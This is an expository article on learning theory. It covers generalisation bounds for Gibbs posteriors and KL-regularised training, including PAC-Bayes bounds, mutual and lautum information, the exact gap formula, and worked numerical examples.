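# Generalisation bounds for Gibbs posteriors and KL-regularised training

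## Gibbs posteriors, KL penalties and the generalisation gap

A Gibbs posterior is a probability distribution over the models that a learning algorithm could output. It reweights a prior, a distribution fixed before seeing any data, by a factor that falls exponentially with each model's average loss on the training data. In physics, the same formula is called the Boltzmann distribution, and it makes low-energy states more likely. In machine learning, it arises wherever training balances fit to the data against a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior. Bayesian inference is a special case, and gradient descent with added noise approaches a Gibbs posterior under suitable conditions.

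A learner of this kind usually does somewhat better on its training data than on new data. Generalisation bounds are mathematical limits on the size of that difference.

### The learning problem

Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bounds*, set out the standard vocabulary. A sample S consists of n examples Z₁, …, Zₙ, each an independent draw from one unknown distribution. A hypothesis w is anything the learner can output, from a single threshold to the full set of weights of a neural network. A loss function ℓ(w, z) scores hypothesis w on example z. In classification it is often 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and in regression it is often the squared error. Two averages of the loss matter:

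L_S(w) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(w, Zᵢ), the empirical risk or training loss,

L(w) = E[ℓ(w, Z)], the population risk, which is the expected loss on a fresh example.

The learner can compute the first but not the second. The generalisation gap is L(w) − L_S(w).

For one hypothesis chosen before the data arrive, the gap is plain sampling noise and shrinks like 1/√n. The difficulty begins when the data do the choosing, because a hypothesis can win by having been lucky on this particular sample. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives the classical remedy for a finite set of M hypotheses and a loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − ε, every hypothesis in the set satisfies

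L(w) ≤ L_S(w) + √( log(M/ε) / 2n ).

With 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples, a best training error of 0.26 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.322, which is a useful guarantee. Alquier then applies the formula to a small neural network with 1,000,100 weights, each +1 or −1, trained on 10,000 images. Even with zero training error, the bound on the error rate is about 5.9. (Alquier prints 13.58, apparently by mistake, but the conclusion is the same.) An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it holds for every predictor.

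Counting hypotheses is a crude way to charge for choice, since it costs the same whether the learner ends up with an obvious candidate or a bizarre one. The alternative is to let the learner output a distribution ρ over hypotheses, draw a hypothesis W from it, and charge for the distance between ρ and the prior π. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence,

KL(ρ‖π) = E_ρ[ log( ρ(w)/π(w) ) ],

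the expected log-ratio of the two densities, with the expectation under the first. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. It is infinite if ρ puts weight where π has none. Swapping the arguments generally changes its value. If ρ puts all its weight on one hypothesis, the divergence is log(1/π(w)), which for a uniform prior over M hypotheses is log M, the same charge as before. The KL divergence therefore extends the counting argument to infinite sets and to learners that hedge.

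Most results also need some control over how wildly the loss can vary. A loss is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Formally, for every real t and every w,

E[ exp( t·(L(w) − ℓ(w, Z)) ) ] ≤ exp( t²σ²/2 ).

Any loss between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2, and averaging over n independent examples reduces the scale to σ/√n. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) uses a weaker condition, in which the sub-Gaussian inequality need only hold after averaging over hypotheses drawn from the prior.

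### Why the minimiser is a Gibbs posterior

Suppose the learner may choose any distribution ρ at all, and picks the one that minimises

F(ρ) = E_ρ[L_S] + KL(ρ‖π)/γ.

The first term is the average training loss of a hypothesis drawn from ρ. The positive number γ, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the result follows the training loss: the larger γ is, the lighter the penalty. Now write down the Gibbs posterior as a candidate:

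ρ_γ(w) = π(w) · exp(−γ L_S(w)) / Z_γ, with Z_γ = E_π[ exp(−γ L_S) ].

The normalising constant Z_γ is the partition function. Taking logarithms gives

log ρ_γ(w) = log π(w) − γ L_S(w) − log Z_γ.

Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence from an arbitrary ρ to ρ_γ gives

KL(ρ‖ρ_γ) = KL(ρ‖π) + γ E_ρ[L_S] + log Z_γ.

The first two terms on the right are γ times the learner's objective. Dividing by γ and rearranging,

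F(ρ) = −(1/γ) log Z_γ + KL(ρ‖ρ_γ)/γ.

The first term does not depend on ρ. The second is never negative and is zero only at ρ = ρ_γ. So the Gibbs posterior is the unique minimiser, and the minimum of the objective is −(1/γ) log Z_γ. Alquier proves this the same way and credits the general result to Donsker and Varadhan. The proof does not assume convexity, smoothness or independent examples, so it also applies to neural networks.

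In *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization*, Perlaza, Bisson and colleagues (2022) show that the penalised problem always has a solution when the prior is a probability distribution, whereas plain minimisation of the training loss may have none. They also show that, at any finite γ, the Gibbs posterior and the prior assign probability zero to the same sets of hypotheses. A hypothesis with positive prior probability therefore keeps positive posterior probability as long as its training loss is finite, and no amount of data can give posterior probability to a hypothesis that the prior excludes.

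The penalty can also be written as a constraint. If the Gibbs posterior lies at KL divergence κ from the prior, then it has the lowest average training loss of all distributions within κ of the prior. Any distribution in that ball with a lower training loss would also have a lower F, but the Gibbs posterior minimises F. *A Unified Framework for Training-Dataset Aggregation and Exact Machine Unlearning* (2026) states this result as a lemma. Setting a penalty weight is therefore equivalent to setting a KL budget, although the γ that matches a given budget depends on the sample.

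The direction of the divergence matters too. Perlaza and colleagues also treat the reversed penalty, KL(π‖ρ). The ratio of the resulting minimiser's density to the prior falls as 1/(training loss + constant), much more gently than an exponential, so the minimiser is not a Gibbs posterior with the same loss.

Notation differs enough between papers to cause mistakes. Here γ multiplies the average training loss, as in Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*. Alquier writes λ for the same quantity, as do Hellström and colleagues. Perlaza and colleagues use λ for the weight on the penalty, which is 1/γ, as do Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola (2026) in *Equivalence Between Nested Gibbs Measures and Log-Linear Combinations of Gibbs Measures*. A λ of 0.01 can therefore mean either γ = 0.01 or γ = 100, depending on the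 paper. Some PAC-Bayes bounds use a per-example parameter, which has to be multiplied by n to recover γ. "Low temperature" always means large γ.

### From the prior to empirical risk minimisation

A small example shows what γ does. Three classifiers, A, B and C, get 6, 4 and 2 of 20 training examples wrong, so their training losses are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Their prior weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the prior favours the classifiers with higher training loss.

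| γ | weight of A | weight of B | weight of C | average training loss | KL from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.230 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.353 | 0.197 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 0.165 | 0.323 |
| 20 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 0.124 | 0.915 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.101 | 1.548 |
| → ∞ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 1.609 |

At γ = 10 the objective F is 0.197 for the Gibbs posterior, 0.230 for the prior, and 0.261 for a distribution that puts all its weight on C. Moving from the prior to C increases F because the KL divergence is log 5 ≈ 1.609, and a tenth of that exceeds the gain in fit. As γ increases, the weight of B rises and then falls, because a hypothesis gains weight only while its training loss is below the posterior average, and that average drops below B's loss of 0.20 at γ ≈ 4.6.

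The average training loss under the Gibbs posterior never rises as γ grows. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025) show in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* that its slope in γ is minus the variance of the training loss under that posterior. One row of the table can be computed from another without a new pass over the data. Bermudez and colleagues show that raising the density ratio ρ_γ/π to a power α and renormalising against the prior gives the Gibbs posterior at αγ. For example, squaring the ratios in the second row and renormalising gives the third row.

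At γ = 0 the data have no influence and the posterior equals the prior. As γ → ∞ the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest training loss, which is empirical risk minimisation. Perlaza and colleagues describe this limit in more detail. If several hypotheses tie for the lowest loss, they share the weight in proportion to their prior mass. For example, if A had also made only 2 errors, A and C would end up with 5/7 and 2/7. If the best-fitting hypotheses lie outside the prior's support, the posterior concentrates on the best ones within it. If the prior is continuous, such as a Gaussian over network weights, and the minimiser is a single point, that point has probability zero at every finite γ. The posterior then concentrates ever more tightly around it, and its KL divergence from the prior grows without limit, whereas in the example above the divergence stays below log 5.

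### Where Gibbs posteriors arise

Bayesian inference is the oldest case. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, ℓ(w, (x, y)) = −log p(y | x, w), then exp(−n L_S(w)) is the likelihood of the labels, and the Gibbs posterior at γ = n is the posterior given by Bayes' rule. Germain and colleagues use this to connect PAC-Bayesian theory with Bayesian inference, and point out that the partition function becomes the marginal likelihood, which Bayesians use to compare models. The log-loss is in general unbounded, so theorems for losses between 0 and 1 do not cover it. A standard risk bound at γ = n also contains a constant term that does not shrink as n grows, whereas at γ = √n this term tends to zero.

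PAC-Bayes bounds in learning theory lead to the same formula. They are high-probability upper limits on the risk of a randomised predictor in terms of the KL divergence of its distribution ρ from the prior. Several of them have the form "average training loss plus KL/γ plus terms that do not involve ρ", so the distribution that minimises the bound is a Gibbs posterior. Noisy gradient training is a third case, because under conditions on the loss, the long-run distribution of Langevin dynamics (gradient descent with added Gaussian noise) is a Gibbs posterior whose γ depends on the noise level.

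Exact Gibbs posteriors are rare in practice. Maurer and colleagues call the Gibbs posterior an idealisation that cannot be sampled directly. A common substitute minimises the same objective F over a convenient family of distributions, such as Gaussians with adjustable mean and variance. Since F(ρ) differs from KL(ρ‖ρ_γ)/γ only by a constant, the minimiser is the member of the family closest to the Gibbs posterior ρ_γ in this divergence. It is generally not a Gibbs posterior itself. The two coincide only if the family contains the Gibbs posterior, as it does for linear regression with squared loss and a Gaussian prior.

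A bound that holds for every ρ also covers the Gaussian substitute, but a result whose proof relies on the exponential form of ρ_γ does not carry over without a further argument about the distance between the Gaussian and ρ_γ. *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* (2015) gives such an argument for convergence rates. It shows that, where PAC-Bayes bounds are available, the approximation converges to the best possible prediction at the same rate as the exact posterior, provided that the KL divergence between them is suitably controlled. Which results apply to a model trained with a KL penalty can therefore depend on which distributions the training could have reached.

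### What a guarantee can be about

The learner has two sources of randomness, the sample and the draw of W from the posterior, and a bound can treat them in different ways. For example, suppose the three classifiers all have a true error rate of 0.20, so their training losses differ only by chance. This is quite possible, since the standard deviation of an observed error rate is about 0.09 with 20 examples.

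A single-draw bound limits the gap of the hypothesis W that the learner draws, with high probability over both the sample and the draw. It replaces the KL divergence with the log density ratio log(ρ(W)/π(W)). At γ = 10 the learner outputs C with probability 0.53, in which case the gap is 0.20 − 0.10 = +0.10 and the log ratio is 0.97. It outputs A with probability 0.18, in which case the gap is −0.10 and the log ratio is −1.03.

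Averaged over draws from the posterior for one sample, the gap at γ = 10 is 0.20 − 0.165 = 0.035, and the log density ratio averages to the KL divergence, 0.323. PAC-Bayes bounds usually apply to this kind of average. They hold with high probability over the sample and for all posteriors ρ at once, so the learner may look at the data and then choose the ρ that minimises the bound. Hellström and colleagues stress that single-draw bounds lose this uniformity, because each applies to one particular posterior. Single-draw bounds are closer to practice in deep learning, though, where people normally train one network and use it.

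The expectation over samples is the gap averaged over both the draw of W and all possible samples of size n. At γ = 0 it is exactly zero, because W is then independent of S, even though the gap for the particular sample above is −0.03. For every positive γ it is at least zero, and Aminian and colleagues give an exact formula for it in terms of the information shared by W and S. Expectations are the easiest to calculate with, but the average can be small even if an occasional sample is very bad.

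A practitioner may also average the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by ρ, instead of drawing one hypothesis. Alquier notes that if the loss is convex in the prediction, the risk of the averaged predictor is at most the posterior average of the risks, so a bound on that average also bounds the risk of the averaged predictor. The 0–1 classification loss is not convex, so a majority vote needs separate treatment.

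The same example also shows that the gap is not a function of γ and n alone. If the three true error rates are all 0.20, the posterior-average gap rises from −0.03 at γ = 0 to 0.076 at γ = 20 and approaches 0.10 as γ grows further. If the true error rates equal the training losses, the gap is zero at every γ. The sample, n and every number in the table are the same in both cases, and only the data distribution differs.

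Many existing bounds depend on little more than γ/n, the inverse temperature per training example, and are informative when γ is small compared with n. Maurer and colleagues observe that such bounds hold equally for data with random labels. A large enough network can fit random labels almost perfectly while still getting half of all new two-class examples wrong. For models that flexible, any bound that ignores the labels must be vacuous once γ exceeds n, and ordinary Bayesian inference corresponds to γ = n. The different routes to a bound give different answers about how the gap depends on γ, n and the data, and about how much of that dependence can be established from the training sample alone.

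## Information-theoretic bounds and the exact formula

The more a learner's output depends on its training sample, the more easily the learner can select a hypothesis that fits the sample by chance. Information theory provides measures of this dependence, which give an upper bound on the expected generalisation gap for learners in general and an exact formula for Gibbs posteriors.

### Two measures of dependence

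Write ρ_S for the Gibbs posterior computed from sample S at inverse temperature γ, and ρ̄ for its average over all samples, ρ̄(w) = E_S[ρ_S(w)]. An observer who knows the learner and the data distribution, but not the sample, would predict the output W with ρ̄. The mutual information between output and sample is the average divergence of the actual posterior from that prediction:

I(W;S) = E_S[ KL(ρ_S‖ρ̄) ].

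Equivalently, it is the KL divergence from the joint law of (W, S) to the product law, which pairs W with an independent sample that had no part in producing it. Swapping the two arguments gives the lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards):

Lau(W;S) = E_S[ KL(ρ̄‖ρ_S) ].

The mutual information and the lautum information are both zero exactly when W and S are independent. If the learner chooses among k hypotheses, the mutual information cannot exceed log k, but the lautum information can be infinite. This happens when some samples rule out a hypothesis that other samples allow, as in plain empirical risk minimisation. A Gibbs posterior at finite γ avoids this as long as the losses are finite, because it excludes only the hypotheses that the prior excludes.

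Mutual information is also close to what the KL penalty charges for. For any prior π,

E_S[ KL(ρ_S‖π) ] = I(W;S) + KL(ρ̄‖π),

so the average penalty is the mutual information plus a charge for the mismatch between the prior and the average posterior. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, arrive at the Gibbs posterior from this direction. They would like to minimise the training loss plus I(W;S)/γ, but the mutual information depends on the unknown data distribution. Replacing it with the larger quantity on the left gives a problem that the learner can solve, and the solution is the Gibbs posterior.

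### From information to a bound on the gap

Hellström and colleagues trace this line of work to a 2006 paper by Zhang and then to two more recent ones. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015), Russo and Zou studied analysts who look at the data before deciding which result to report. They showed that the mutual information between the available results and the analyst's choice controls the bias of the reported result. This information adds up over successive steps, so an analyst can keep the total within a fixed limit. Xu and Raginsky extended the argument to learning algorithms with infinitely many hypotheses.

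The proof starts from an inequality that the previous section has in effect already proved. For any two distributions P and Q and any function g,

KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[g] − log E_Q[exp(g)].

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality is KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[g] − log E_Q[e^g]. With g = −γL_S and Q = π, it means that no distribution achieves a lower penalised loss than the Gibbs posterior. If instead P is the joint law of (W, S), Q is the product of their marginal laws, and g = t(L(W) − L_S(W)) for a number t, then the left side is I(W;S) and E_P[g] is t times the expected generalisation gap.

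The remaining term needs two assumptions: the n examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the loss is sub-Gaussian with scale σ over the data for every hypothesis w. Under the product law W is independent of S, so one can fix W = w and average over the sample. The average loss has scale σ/√n, hence E_Q[exp(g)] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2n), and

I(W;S) ≥ t·gap − t²σ²/(2n).

The right side is largest at t = n·gap/σ², where it equals n·gap²/(2σ²). Rearranging,

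|gap| ≤ √( 2σ² I(W;S) / n ).

Xu and Raginsky apply the inequality to L_S(W) directly, but under the product law L_S(W) also varies with W, so its spread need not shrink like 1/√n. Subtracting each hypothesis's population risk L(w) inside g removes this extra spread, and their theorem holds as stated.

The proof uses only t > 0 to bound a positive gap, so only the loss's lower tail has to be controlled. Since e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, a non-negative loss whose mean square is at most M for every hypothesis satisfies the condition with σ² = M, however heavy its upper tail.

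With k hypotheses and losses between 0 and 1, I(W;S) is at most log k, so the gap is at most √(log k / (2n)). The union bound gives the same rate. The information bound is tighter whenever the learner's choice varies little from sample to sample.

The bound is on the expected gap, in which positive and negative gaps can cancel. For the expected absolute gap, Xu and Raginsky prove a bound of √(2σ²(I + log 2)/n), which stays positive at zero information because sampling noise remains. Guarantees that hold with high probability require more data. To keep the gap below α with probability at least 1 − β, their result requires a sample of size (8σ²/α²)·(I/β + log(2/β)). The information term is divided by β, so cutting the failure probability from 10% to 1% multiplies that term by ten.

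### The exact formula

For a Gibbs posterior the expected gap is

gap = ( I(W;S) + Lau(W;S) ) / γ.

Aminian, Bu and colleagues first published this in 2021, in *An Exact Characterization of the Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*. The sum in the numerator is the symmetrised KL information. The proof takes a few lines. Writing out both divergences,

I + Lau = E_joint[ log ρ_S(W) − log ρ̄(W) ] + E_product[ log ρ̄(W) − log ρ_S(W) ].

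W has the same distribution ρ̄ under both laws, so the two terms in log ρ̄(W) cancel:

I + Lau = E_joint[ log ρ_S(W) ] − E_product[ log ρ_S(W) ].

Now substitute the Gibbs log-density, log ρ_S(W) = log π(W) − γL_S(W) − log Z_γ(S). The first term depends only on W and the last only on S. Each therefore has the same expectation under both laws and cancels. Only the loss term depends on the two together, and it leaves

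I + Lau = γ · ( E_product[L_S(W)] − E_joint[L_S(W)] ).

Under the joint law of W and S, the expectation of L_S(W) is the expected training loss. Under the product law, W is independent of S, so the expectation is the expected population risk. The difference between these two expectations is the expected generalisation gap.

The exact formula can be checked by hand with two hypotheses A and B of equal prior weight, one training example, and γ = 5. A always has loss 0, while B has loss 0 or 1 with equal probability. The posterior gives B probability 0.5 after a loss of 0 and 0.0067 after a loss of 1, an average of 0.2533. The expected population risk is 0.2533 × 0.5 = 0.1267, the expected training loss is 0.5 × 0.0067 = 0.0033, and the gap is 0.1233. Computed separately from the definitions, I = 0.199 and Lau = 0.417. They sum to 0.617, which is 5 × 0.1233.

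The proof assumes much less than the mutual-information bound does. The posterior must be exactly Gibbs, with the same average training loss in the exponent as in the gap, and the expectations must be finite. The loss need not be bounded or sub-Gaussian. The examples need not be independent, provided that "population risk" means the expected average loss on an independent copy of the whole sample. The theorem of Aminian and colleagues assumes a non-negative loss, but the algebra above does not use that assumption.

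Both kinds of information are non-negative, so the expected gap of a Gibbs posterior is never negative, and it is zero only if the output is independent of the data. Aminian and colleagues also use Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the distance between two distributions by their divergence, to show that the gap is at least 1/γ times the squared L1 distance between the joint and product distributions.

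The expected gap is not in general a concave function of the data distribution, although their papers argue that it is. Concavity would mean that mixing data from several domains gives a gap at least as large as the average over the domains, and in the journal version Aminian and colleagues use this to explain why mixed training data can generalise poorly. The example with A and B becomes a counterexample when we add a second domain in which B's loss is always 0.4. In the second domain the posterior is the same for every sample, so the gap is zero. The average gap over the two domains is 0.062, but the gap for an equal mixture of them is 0.058. This does not affect the exact formula.

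The average posterior ρ̄ is awkward to work with, and Aminian and colleagues give a second version without it. Let ρ* be the Gibbs distribution that uses the true population risk L in place of L_S, with the same prior and the same γ. The gap is then

gap = E_S[ KL(ρ_S‖ρ*) + KL(ρ*‖ρ_S) ] / γ,

by the same cancellation. This makes the gap a measure of how far the posterior strays from the one that the learner would have computed with unlimited data at the same temperature.

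### Combining the two results

The exact formula involves the unknown data distribution, so on its own it gives no number. Together with the mutual-information bound it does. Because the lautum information is non-negative, I ≤ γ·gap. Inserting this in the bound gives

gap ≤ √( 2σ² I / n ) ≤ √( 2σ² γ · gap / n ).

The gap now appears on both sides. Squaring and dividing by it leaves

gap ≤ 2σ²γ/n,

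which is γ/(2n) for losses between 0 and 1. The same step also limits the information, since I ≤ γ·gap ≤ 2σ²γ²/n. A Gibbs posterior with γ = √n and losses between 0 and 1 therefore reveals at most half a nat about its sample, whatever the size of the model and whatever the data distribution.

Earlier work had proved weaker or narrower versions. The Gibbs posterior is differentially private, which means that one example can have only a limited effect on the output. Xu and Raginsky used this to show that I ≤ 2γ, so the gap is at most √(γ/n). With 10,000 examples and γ = 100, this bound is 0.1, while γ/(2n) is 0.005. For losses between 0 and 1, Raginsky, Rakhlin and colleagues had proved the γ/(2n) bound in 2016 by a different argument. (The journal paper of Aminian and colleagues lists that result as γ/n, but their conference paper and Xu and Raginsky both give γ/(2n).) A later bound of 4σ²γ/n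 covers unbounded losses, but requires them to be sub-Gaussian under the posterior instead of under the data distribution.

Combining the two results recovers a known constant for bounded losses, extends the bound to unbounded losses, and can tighten it further. If the lautum information is at least C times the mutual information, the bound improves to 2σ²γ/((1 + C)n). When the posterior is Gaussian with a fixed covariance and a mean that is linear in the data, C is at least 1, which halves the bound.

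The "supersample" version starts with 2n examples in n pairs, and a fair coin for each pair decides which member goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information measures how much W reveals about the coins, given all 2n examples. It cannot exceed n log 2, even where I(W;S) is infinite. Aminian and colleagues show that the gap is 2/γ times the conditional symmetrised information. For losses between 0 and 1, the same combination gives a bound of γ/n, twice the earlier one.

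A small gap is only useful if the training loss is also low, and Xu and Raginsky bound both together. Let w* be the hypothesis with the lowest population risk in a countable set. The Gibbs posterior does at least as well on the penalised objective as a learner that always outputs w*, so its expected training loss is at most L(w*) + log(1/π(w*))/γ. Adding the bound on the gap,

E[L(W)] ≤ L(w*) + log(1/π(w*))/γ + γ/(2n).

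A larger γ lowers the second term and raises the third. With a uniform prior over k hypotheses, γ = √(2n log k) minimises the bound, and the expected risk exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most √(2 log k / n). For 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, this gives γ ≈ 96 and an excess of at most 0.096, with each of the two terms contributing half.

### Estimating a Gaussian mean

Aminian and colleagues work through an example where every quantity has a closed form. The learner estimates the mean of a random variable Z from n examples, with squared loss (z − w)² and a Gaussian prior. In one dimension, when the data and prior both have variance 1, completing the square shows that the Gibbs posterior is Gaussian with variance 1/(1 + 2γ). Its mean is a weighted average of the sample average and the prior mean, with weight 2γ/(1 + 2γ) on the sample average.

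In the expected gap, everything cancels except the covariance between W and the sample average, which the gap counts twice:

gap = 2·Cov(W, Z̄) = 4γ / ( n(1 + 2γ) ).

With n = 100 and γ = 50, this is 2/101 ≈ 0.0198.

We can compute the mutual and lautum information by treating W as a noisy measurement of the sample average. The signal has variance (100/101)²/100 and the noise has variance 1/101, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 100/101. If the data are also Gaussian, the mutual information is half the logarithm of one plus this ratio, ½·log(1.990) ≈ 0.344. The lautum information is the ratio minus the mutual information, about 0.646. Their sum is 100/101, which equals 50 × 2/101, as the formula requires.

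The average KL divergence from the prior is much larger, about 1.82 if the prior has the right mean. Most of it comes from the posterior being narrower than the prior, which is the same for every sample and so gives no information about any particular one.

| γ (n = 100) | I | Lau | I + Lau | expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.091 | 0.0182 |
| 50 | 0.344 | 0.646 | 0.990 | 0.0198 |
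| 500 | 1.198 | 8.792 | 9.990 | 0.0200 |
| 5,000 | 2.308 | 97.68 | 99.99 | 0.0200 |
| → ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0.0200 |

As γ grows, the posterior shrinks to a point at the sample average. An exact real number can carry unlimited information, so I(W;S) diverges, but only as ½·log γ. The lautum information grows in proportion to γ, so dividing by γ gives a generalisation gap that tends to 2/n. Any bound that grows without limit as I(W;S) increases therefore diverges, even though the gap itself stays finite.

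The bound 2σ²γ/n does not apply here. The spread of the squared loss of hypothesis w grows with the distance of w from the true mean, so no single σ works for every real w. Near the true mean, σ² = 2 would be enough for the lower tail, but the bound at γ = 50 would still be 2, about a hundred times the actual gap.

The gap is still 2/101 and the sum I + Lau is still 100/101 when the data are not Gaussian, as long as their variance is 1. The data distribution affects only how the sum divides between the two terms, and Gaussian data give the largest mutual information and the smallest lautum information.

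### One example at a time

*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) replaces the information about the whole sample with the information about each single example:

gap ≤ (1/n) · Σᵢ √( 2σ² I(W;Zᵢ) ).

For independent examples, the terms I(W;Zᵢ) add up to at most I(W;S), so the bound that uses them is never worse than the original. It can also stay finite where the original is infinite. In the Gaussian example, I(W;Zᵢ) approaches only ½·log(n/(n − 1)) as γ → ∞.

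Aminian and colleagues find that this bound still has the wrong rate in the Gaussian example. With γ = n/2, the mutual information between the output and each example is ½·log(1 + 1/(2n)) nats, which is of order 1/n, but the bound depends on its square root and so is of order 1/√n. If the prior has the right mean, the bound is about 0.10 at n = 100 and 0.010 at n = 10,000. The true gaps are 0.0198 and 0.0002, about five and fifty times smaller.

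Although the exact formula has no square root, we cannot apply it to one example at a time and add up the results. In the Gaussian example with n = 100 and γ = 50, the symmetrised information about each example is exactly 1/200, so the hundred terms add up to 0.5, while the true total is 0.990. The conditional law of W given one example averages over the other n − 1 examples, and a mixture of Gibbs posteriors is generally not a Gibbs posterior. The mixture's log-density is no longer linear in the loss, so the cancellation in the proof fails.

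The sum can also err in the other direction. Aminian and colleagues give an example with two fair random bits and a binary output W. If both bits are 0, W is a fair coin, and otherwise W is 1 with high probability p. When p = 0.96, the two single-bit terms add up to 0.251, below the joint value of 0.274. When p = 0.9996, they add up to 0.840, above the joint value of 0.733. This learner is not a Gibbs posterior for an average of two per-example losses, because its log-odds are not additive across examples. The example shows that lautum information lacks the chain rule that makes mutual information easy to split, and the Gaussian case shows that the problem also affects Gibbs posteriors.

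### Where the formula stops holding

A regulariser that depends on the data changes the formula. Suppose that the learner minimises L_S(w) + λR(w, S) plus the KL penalty. The log-density then contains an extra term that depends on W and S together and does not cancel. Aminian and colleagues obtain

gap = (I + Lau)/γ − λ·( E_product[R(W,S)] − E_joint[R(W,S)] ).

The correction is zero if R depends on w alone, as ordinary weight decay does, because one can absorb such a term into the prior. Researchers have modelled dropout, for example, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, as a data-dependent penalty. If R(W,S) is sub-Gaussian over the data with scale σ_R for every hypothesis, the correction is at most λσ_R√(2I) in absolute value.

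For a penalty R = ‖w − T(S)‖² that pulls the output towards a statistic T of the data, the correction is 2λ times the trace of the covariance between W and T(S). Aminian and colleagues' corollary omits the factor 2, but the Gaussian example confirms that it is needed. If T is the sample average and λ = 1, the penalty doubles the weight of the data, so the learner is the ordinary Gibbs posterior at γ = 100, with a gap of 0.0199. Dividing I + Lau by the nominal γ = 50 gives 0.0398, and subtracting the correction with the factor 2, which is 0.0199, gives the same gap.

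The gap can be negative. For example, a penalty of 3(w + Z̄)² pulls the estimate towards minus the sample average, so W is negatively correlated with the data and the expected loss on new data is lower than the training loss.

Testing on a different loss from the one in the exponent has a similar effect. The usual case is a classifier trained on log-loss and judged by its error rate. The formula still gives the gap in log-loss exactly, but it doesn't determine the size or sign of the gap in error rate. The mutual-information bound still applies, since its proof works for any function of W and S. If σ_train and σ_test are the scales of the two losses, then I ≤ 2σ_train²γ²/n, and the gap in the test loss is at most 2·σ_train·σ_test·γ/n in absolute value. When both losses lie between 0 and 1, this is again γ/(2n).

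Approximate sampling is harder to handle because the proof uses the density itself. Noisy gradient methods, for instance, come close to the Gibbs posterior under certain conditions, but closeness in the Wasserstein distance (the cost of moving one distribution onto the other) does not control log-densities. Suppose that the learner actually samples from some other distribution Q_S, with average Q̄ over samples. The expression for KL(ρ‖ρ_γ) from the previous section, applied to both Q_S and Q̄, gives

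γ·gap = I(W;S) + E_S[ KL(Q̄‖ρ_S) − KL(Q_S‖ρ_S) ].

If Q_S = ρ_S, the bracket reduces to the lautum information. Otherwise the sampler's error, KL(Q_S‖ρ_S), enters with a minus sign, so the gap may not be positive. For losses between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality gives a cruder estimate that is easier to use. If KL(Q_S‖ρ_S) ≤ κ for every sample, replacing ρ_S with Q_S changes the expected gap by at most √(2κ). Even κ = 0.001 allows a change of about 0.045, which can easily exceed the gap.

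Exact formulas of this kind exist for every learning algorithm. In *The Method of Gaps*, Perlaza and Zou (2024) derive them systematically by comparing the algorithm either with a Gibbs posterior over models or with a worst-case distribution over the data, which also has Gibbs form. They present the formulas as conceptual descriptions, not as a way to compute the generalisation gap, because the divergences in them are as hard to estimate as the gap itself.

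Other penalties lead to other weights. An f-divergence replaces the logarithm in the KL divergence with a general convex function f of the density ratio. Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Error of f-Divergence Stabilized Algorithms via Duality*, show that, with a penalty weight of 1/γ, the minimiser satisfies

f′( ρ_S(w)/π(w) ) = −γ·( L_S(w) + β_S ),

where the number β_S makes the total probability equal to 1. They find β_S by solving a one-dimensional dual problem. The weights are exponential in the loss for the KL penalty, but with f(x) = (x − 1)², for example, they fall linearly. They would then become negative for some hypotheses if γ were too large, and their solution no longer applies.

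Part of the proof of the exact formula still works after this change. Because β_S depends only on the sample, it cancels as the partition function did, and γ times the gap is the expectation of f′(ρ_S(W)/π(W)) under the joint law minus its expectation under the product law. This difference is never negative, because f′ is increasing, but it equals the symmetrised KL information only when the penalty is the KL divergence.

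### Counterexamples to mutual-information bounds

The Gaussian example shows that I(W;S) can be infinite while the gap is small. In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) show that information-theoretic bounds can fail just as completely for gradient descent on convex losses with bounded slope over a bounded set, a standard setting where the algorithm provably reaches the best possible rate of 1/√n. They first prove a mutual-information bound for this setting and exhibit a learner for which it is tight up to a constant, so its weakness for gradient descent does not come from a loose derivation.

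In this construction, each example is a string of random bits whose length grows exponentially with n. By chance, some positions are 0 in all n training examples. Gradient descent moves each of the corresponding weights by one small step of about n^(−3/2) and leaves the other weights much closer to zero. The final weights therefore show which positions were 0 throughout the sample, and this identifies the training data almost perfectly. The mutual information is at least of order n³ and the conditional mutual information at least of order n, so neither bound goes to zero as n grows, although the true generalisation gap shrinks at the rate 1/√n.

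Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights does not help. Noise large enough to hide the pattern changes the loss by a constant amount when summed over exponentially many coordinates. Two standard PAC-Bayes bounds for gradient descent also fail on this construction.

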